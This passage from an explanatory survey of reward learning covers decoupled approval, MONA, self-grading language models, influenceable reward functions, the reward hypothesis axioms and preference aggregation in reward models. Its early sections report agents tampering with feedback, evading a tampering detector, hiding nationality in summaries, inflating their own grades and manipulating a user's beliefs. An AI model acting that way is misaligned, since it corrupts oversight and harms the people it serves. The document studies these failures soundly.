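| What the robot asks about | Average reading for fetching coffee | Average reading for knocking the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| An independently drawn action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

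With independent draws, knocking the sensor raises the readings for both actions equally, so coffee stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that their policy-gradient method makes the same average update as it would with honest feedback, provided tampering adds the same amount whatever the question. The method can fail if tampering favours particular answers. For example, if knocking the sensor added 10 only to the readings for questions about knocking, those readings would average 5, compared with 1 for coffee.

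The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback, so the agents could change the recorded feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
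| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from maximising approval one step at a time, and decoupling reduces tampering to the rate of an agent that gains nothing from it. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that was new to it, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tests resistance to tampering but not whether human supervisors can foresee an action's consequences.

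*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed the one-step approach further. In one of its tasks, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box falling in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, collecting the reward twice. An agent that maximised only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval pushed in a single box. Its objective did not include later rewards, so it had no incentive to block the camera.

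In another experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model was trained to summarize loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide based on the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and with MONA it did not. But the signalling returned when the approval score depended on whether a frozen copy of the model made the correct decision from the summary. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without using its outcome. This restriction prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and MONA doesn't stop an agent from deceiving the overseer in a single step.

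A model that grades its own work has even more direct control over its reward, because it can tamper by giving itself a grade of 1. Africa and Ting prove that if tampering is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r per step, tampering is better by at least 1 − r in every state.

In the experiment on Llama and Mistral, the models that graded themselves received the same prompts whether or not the grade determined the reward. The difference in grade inflation between the two conditions therefore measures the effect of controlling the reward.

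On summarisation, that difference was about 0.37 (0.92 against 0.55). In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models inflated their grades by only about 0.20 when the grades determined the reward, and hardly at all otherwise. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward from inflated grades is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. The summaries probably got worse because the reward no longer depended on their quality.

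Separating the grade from the reward removed these small models' immediate incentive to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could still inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. The experiments on o3 make this worry more plausible, because later versions of o3 acted on what they believed about their grader.

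### When the agent can change the person

All these methods assume that the true reward stays fixed while the agent learns about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic reward MDP adds the person's state of mind, which determines the person's reward function and can change in response to the agent's actions.

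In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns the same action a reward of 100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind.

Suppose the system scores each day by Bob's preferences on that day, and doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. Showing him conspiracy theories for three days is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it instead judged every day by Bob's initial preferences, it would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it would keep him that way.

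Accurate sensors and decoupled feedback would not prevent this, because the system's estimate of Bob's preferences can be correct every day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count. Each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

They also point out that some influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob hates exercise until someone persuades him to try it, after which he loves it and is glad he was persuaded. The rewards could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, so they cannot determine which version of Bob the system should serve.

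## Whether a reward function can represent human utility

Bob's preferences changed when he saw the conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues still assumed that he had a reward function at every moment. Reward learning, IRL and assistance games also assume that a reward function can represent what people want. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated a strong version of this idea in 2004. Under his reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

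### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It starts with a person's preferences over finite histories, including the empty one, and over gambles between them. The person prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they always prefer the histories the first has produced so far to those the second has produced. A reward function represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four in the table are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from the first section.

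| Axiom | What it demands | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to say whether a life in music or in law would be better |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which is better | Preferring a coin toss between two children to simply giving a treat to either |
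| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of breaking a promise, however small, for more coffee |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step may shrink later differences in value by a fixed factor, but may not reverse them | Wanting one round trip for coffee but not two |

The last axiom is the new one. Write t·A for a history in which step t happens first and A follows. Each step t must have a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that makes the person indifferent between these two gambles for any A and B:

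- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

Both gambles offer A and B, and they differ only in which one comes after t. If the factor is 1, waiting loses nothing, and the gambles are equal when each outcome has a 50% probability. If it is 0.9, the delayed outcome needs a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53%, to make up for the delay.

The reward function follows in a few lines. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Setting the expected utilities of the two gambles equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

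u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying this formula at every step turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers more preferences than the usual fixed factor can represent.

The reward function is unique except for its scale, unlike in IRL, because these preferences also cover unfinished histories. A walk that ended for good in the street would be worth 0 under the coffee drinker's own reward function, the same as never leaving, but 4.5 under the shaped one. The person could tell us which value is right, but we can't infer it from their ordinary behaviour.

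The paper also gives an algorithm that builds the reward function from someone's preferences. It finds each discount factor by asking about doing the same thing twice:

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If one round trip for coffee is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9, the factor is 0.9. The person in the first section preferred one trip to none but thought two were worse than one. If two trips are worth 0.5 to them, the factor is −0.5, which the axiom doesn't allow.

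### Fairness and other troublesome preferences

People often care about the combination of events in a history. Suppose a robot hands out one treat on Monday and one on Tuesday, and a parent wants Ann and Ben to get one each, in either order. After any discounting, the robot's reward for handing out Monday's treat is *a* if Ann gets it and *b* if Ben does. Its reward for handing out Tuesday's treat is *c* if Ann gets it and *d* if Ben does.

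| Monday | Tuesday | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | Yes | a + d |
| Ben | Ann | Yes | b + c |
| Ann | Ann | No | a + c |
| Ben | Ben | No | b + d |

The two fair totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unfair ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both fair plans score higher than both unfair plans. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with this structure to prove that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step.

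The parent could work around this by rewarding only "Ann on Monday, Ben on Tuesday". The robot would then be fair if everything went to plan. But if Ann were ill on Monday and Ben got the treat, the robot would give him Tuesday's as well.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward function can make optimal. For a set to qualify, the designer must be able to list the acceptable actions in each state and accept every combination of them. "Always go in the same direction" doesn't meet this condition, because going north and going east are each acceptable in any square, but going north in one square and east in the next is not. A Markov reward function also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

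These are not rare cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function made exactly those policies best. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward function worked for some of the sets, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found that two environments can each have a reward function that expresses a task, even when no single reward function expresses it in both. A reward learned in one environment may therefore fail to express the same task in another.

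A parent might also want a robot that would call an ambulance in an emergency, even if no emergency can happen. Two robots that differ only in this respect produce the same histories, so no reward function can score one higher than the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such preferences because it compares policies only by the histories they produce.

Independence rules out some sensible-looking preferences too. A parent with a single treat may not mind which of two children gets it but still prefer to toss a coin. Expected utility gives the coin toss the average of two equal utilities, so it can't rank the toss above choosing a child.

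Limits on risk are also hard to represent with a reward function. Suppose the coffee drinker wants as much coffee as possible, provided the chance of the robot breaking a cup is at most 10%. A careful trip brings one coffee with no risk, and a reckless trip brings two with a 20% risk, so the careful trip is better. Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin and stays at home on tails. The reckless plan then has only a 10% risk overall and brings twice as much coffee on average, so it is better. Adding the same chance of staying at home to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. If the coin lands heads, the robot takes a 20% risk that its owner would have forbidden without the coin toss. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* argues that this is harder to defend than a mere violation of independence, because the right action now depends on something that might have happened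 but didn't.

The paper responds to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave while pursuing them. If someone orders salad a week ahead and then takes the cake at the till, we can call the cake a lapse without changing the goal we attribute to them. This response is much less convincing for the parent with the treats, who would presumably stand by both fairness and the coin toss after thinking them over.

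### When the designer is someone else

The axioms above apply to preferences over the agent's own stream of observations, which the paper calls subjective goals. An agent built to serve someone else needs objective goals, which are a designer's preferences over the designer's own stream of observations. That stream may contain more than the agent's. For example, a robot might observe only that it is carrying a cup, while its designer also sees whether the robot paid for it.

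The theorem carries over under two further conditions. The designer's preferences over the designer's histories must satisfy all five axioms, so it is no help if the robot's history is simple and the designer's is not. And the reward must depend on what the designer observes. In the paper's version, the designer discounts each reward before sending it, and the agent only adds up what it receives:

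reward sent at step i = γ(ō₁) × … × γ(ōᵢ₋₁) × r(ōᵢ)

Here ōᵢ is the designer's observation at step i. If coffee is worth 10 and each discount factor is 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 8.1 for a coffee on the third step. The designer could instead send the discount factors separately, but standard agents have no input for them.

Such rewards can look arbitrary to the agent. The robot that can't see whether it paid gets a high reward for one cup and a low reward for another that seems identical. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer can write it down, that the agent can learn from it, or that the signal arrives uncorrupted.

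### Adding memory to the state

Designers usually represent preferences that violate only the last axiom with a reward function by including a record of the past in the stream. If Tuesday's state includes who got Monday's treat, the parent can reward the robot for giving Tuesday's treat to the other child, and the robot will be fair even after Ann's illness.

A dislike of variation can also make the best choice depend on earlier payments. Suppose someone receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. They judge a plan by its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. A reward function can encourage this plan only if the state includes the first payment.

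The number of possible histories grows quickly, reaching 2³⁰, or about a billion, after 30 days of treats. If the parent cares only about the totals, though, it is enough to remember how many treats Ann has had, a number from 0 to 30. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to derive the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences themselves. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after any further step. The method applies to problems of fixed length.

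Finding that memory requires knowing the preferences that a reward learner is meant to discover. If its designers leave the count of treats out of the state, the learner cannot represent the parent's wishes, however much data it has. If they include everything that might matter, the learner has far more rewards to estimate. Behaviour in a single environment also leaves one number undetermined for every state, so a state space 31 times as large leaves 31 times as many numbers undetermined.

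In the extreme case, the state could contain the entire history. A designer could then give no reward until the end, when the reward would equal the utility of the whole history. That would represent any utility function over histories of a known length, but the agent would never visit the same state twice and would have little basis for applying what it learned to a new history.

Memory also can't fix every violation of the axioms. It can fix the coin toss case, because "Ben got the treat after a fair toss" can count as a different outcome from "Ben got the treat". But a longer record of the past won't help someone who can't say whether a life in music or a life in law would be better.

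### Values without a common measure

Someone undecided between law and another career may not think the two are equally good. If they did, an extra £100 a year for lawyers would settle the matter. Many people would remain undecided, so no pair of numbers describes their attitude. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the completeness axiom rules out such cases. It borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

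In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) turns this into an objection to assistance games. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and that this is a fact about the values rather than a gap in our knowledge. A robot in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function its principal has, but Spizzirri argues that it can't consider the possibility that the principal has none, because all its hypotheses are utility functions.

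Suppose the robot is booking a course for the undecided person, who says they can't choose between music and law. The robot's closest hypothesis is that the two are worth about the same, so it books whichever is £10 cheaper and scores this as a small but definite improvement. Asking more questions would only raise the probability it assigns to the two being equal, and a broader prior over utility functions wouldn't help either.

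One alternative is to give the robot several utility functions and let it prefer one option to another only when all of them agree. Spizzirri accepts that this represents plural values better. But the robot still has to act when they disagree, and he sees only three ways to do that: apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical on a large scale. He also rejects learning people's preferences about how to settle such conflicts, since those preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way.

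This dilemma seems less damaging than he suggests. People face it too, and someone who picks law without being able to say it is better hasn't obviously made a mistake. A robot that chose arbitrarily between options that no utility function in its set ranks as worse would still avoid everything clearly bad. But it would need to be consistent. If it swapped a music course with a £100 grant for a law course, then swapped the law course for the same music course without the grant, each swap would look acceptable but the person would have lost £100.

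Spizzirri objects more broadly to closed specifications, meaning those that stop changing in response to the people they affect. An assistance robot is still closed by this standard, because it updates its beliefs about the utility function but always assumes that one exists. He accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and he leaves open whether anyone can build a system that avoids the problem.

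### Reward as a summary

One can defend reward functions without claiming that people have true utilities. Abel and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a designer uses a reward function to express a task to an agent, and that what the task is remains a separate question. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for, so two utility functions that produce the same preferences mean the same thing, even if all their numbers differ. On this view, the coffee drinker's 10 for reaching the café summarizes what they choose and need not match any quantity in their head.

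This answer works well for an agent that will face the same kinds of choices as those in the record, but less well when circumstances change. If the coffee drinker has a true utility function, a fitted reward is right or wrong about what they want after the street closes, and more evidence could show which. If the reward only summarizes their choices, several ways of extending it to the new situation may fit those choices equally well, and someone has to choose among them.

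A summary of choices can also leave out what people think of their own preferences. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day but wish they didn't want to smoke. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a minority of economists think preferences are too hard to measure, if they exist at all, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's.

### Three raters and three drinks

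Even if every person has a perfectly good utility function, a group may not. Suppose three raters rank three drinks.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
| 2 | Coffee | Juice | Tea |
| 3 | Juice | Tea | Coffee |

Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

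A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pooled comparisons can match their two-to-one splits only if tea scores log 2, or about 0.69, more than coffee, coffee scores that much more than juice, and juice scores that much more than tea. Together, these differences would require tea to score 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three drinks the same score and so predicts a 50% split for every pair. More raters with the same three rankings wouldn't change this.

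A reward model for text doesn't score an answer directly. It scores a representation, a list of features that a language model extracts from the answer. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the richness of that representation affects the problem. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the reward model predicts the pooled judgements than a predictor that knows the true percentages. For each pair of answers, let p be the true percentage, p̃ the average percentage over all pairs that look the same in the representation, and q the reward model's prediction. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

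excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q)

Here KL is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing what remains into a single score. For the three drinks, with the best possible scores, they are:

| What the representation distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost |
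|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.057 | 0 |
| Only whether a drink is coffee | 0.057 | 0 |
| All three drinks | 0 | 0.057 |

A crude representation hides circular preferences and a detailed one reveals them, but the total is the same. Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation grows only by adding detail, a lower bound on the embedding loss can't rise and a lower bound on the agreement cost can't fall. They extend the result to DPO.

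Dong and colleagues also measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on simulated raters and on real judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As representations grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

The trade-off alone can't produce that result. A reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest loss it could achieve. If the total loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting, limits on the scores, or a larger representation that doesn't preserve every distinction in the smaller one. The result is more persuasive as a warning that better features won't remove the error that comes from disagreement. Training the representation and the reward together doesn't reliably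 find the best balance either. In Dong and colleagues' model of joint training, the process converges only when every answer in the data gets the same reward.

Scoring each option with a single number can also contradict the majority's preferences when those preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose six raters rank tea first, coffee second and juice third, while four rank coffee first, juice second and tea third. Tea wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other drinks. Coffee wins 40% against tea and 100% against juice, for an average of 70%. If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the drinks by their average win rates, so it puts coffee first even though most raters prefer tea to both alternatives.

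Coffee may well be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer drops juice from the comparisons, tea comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind.
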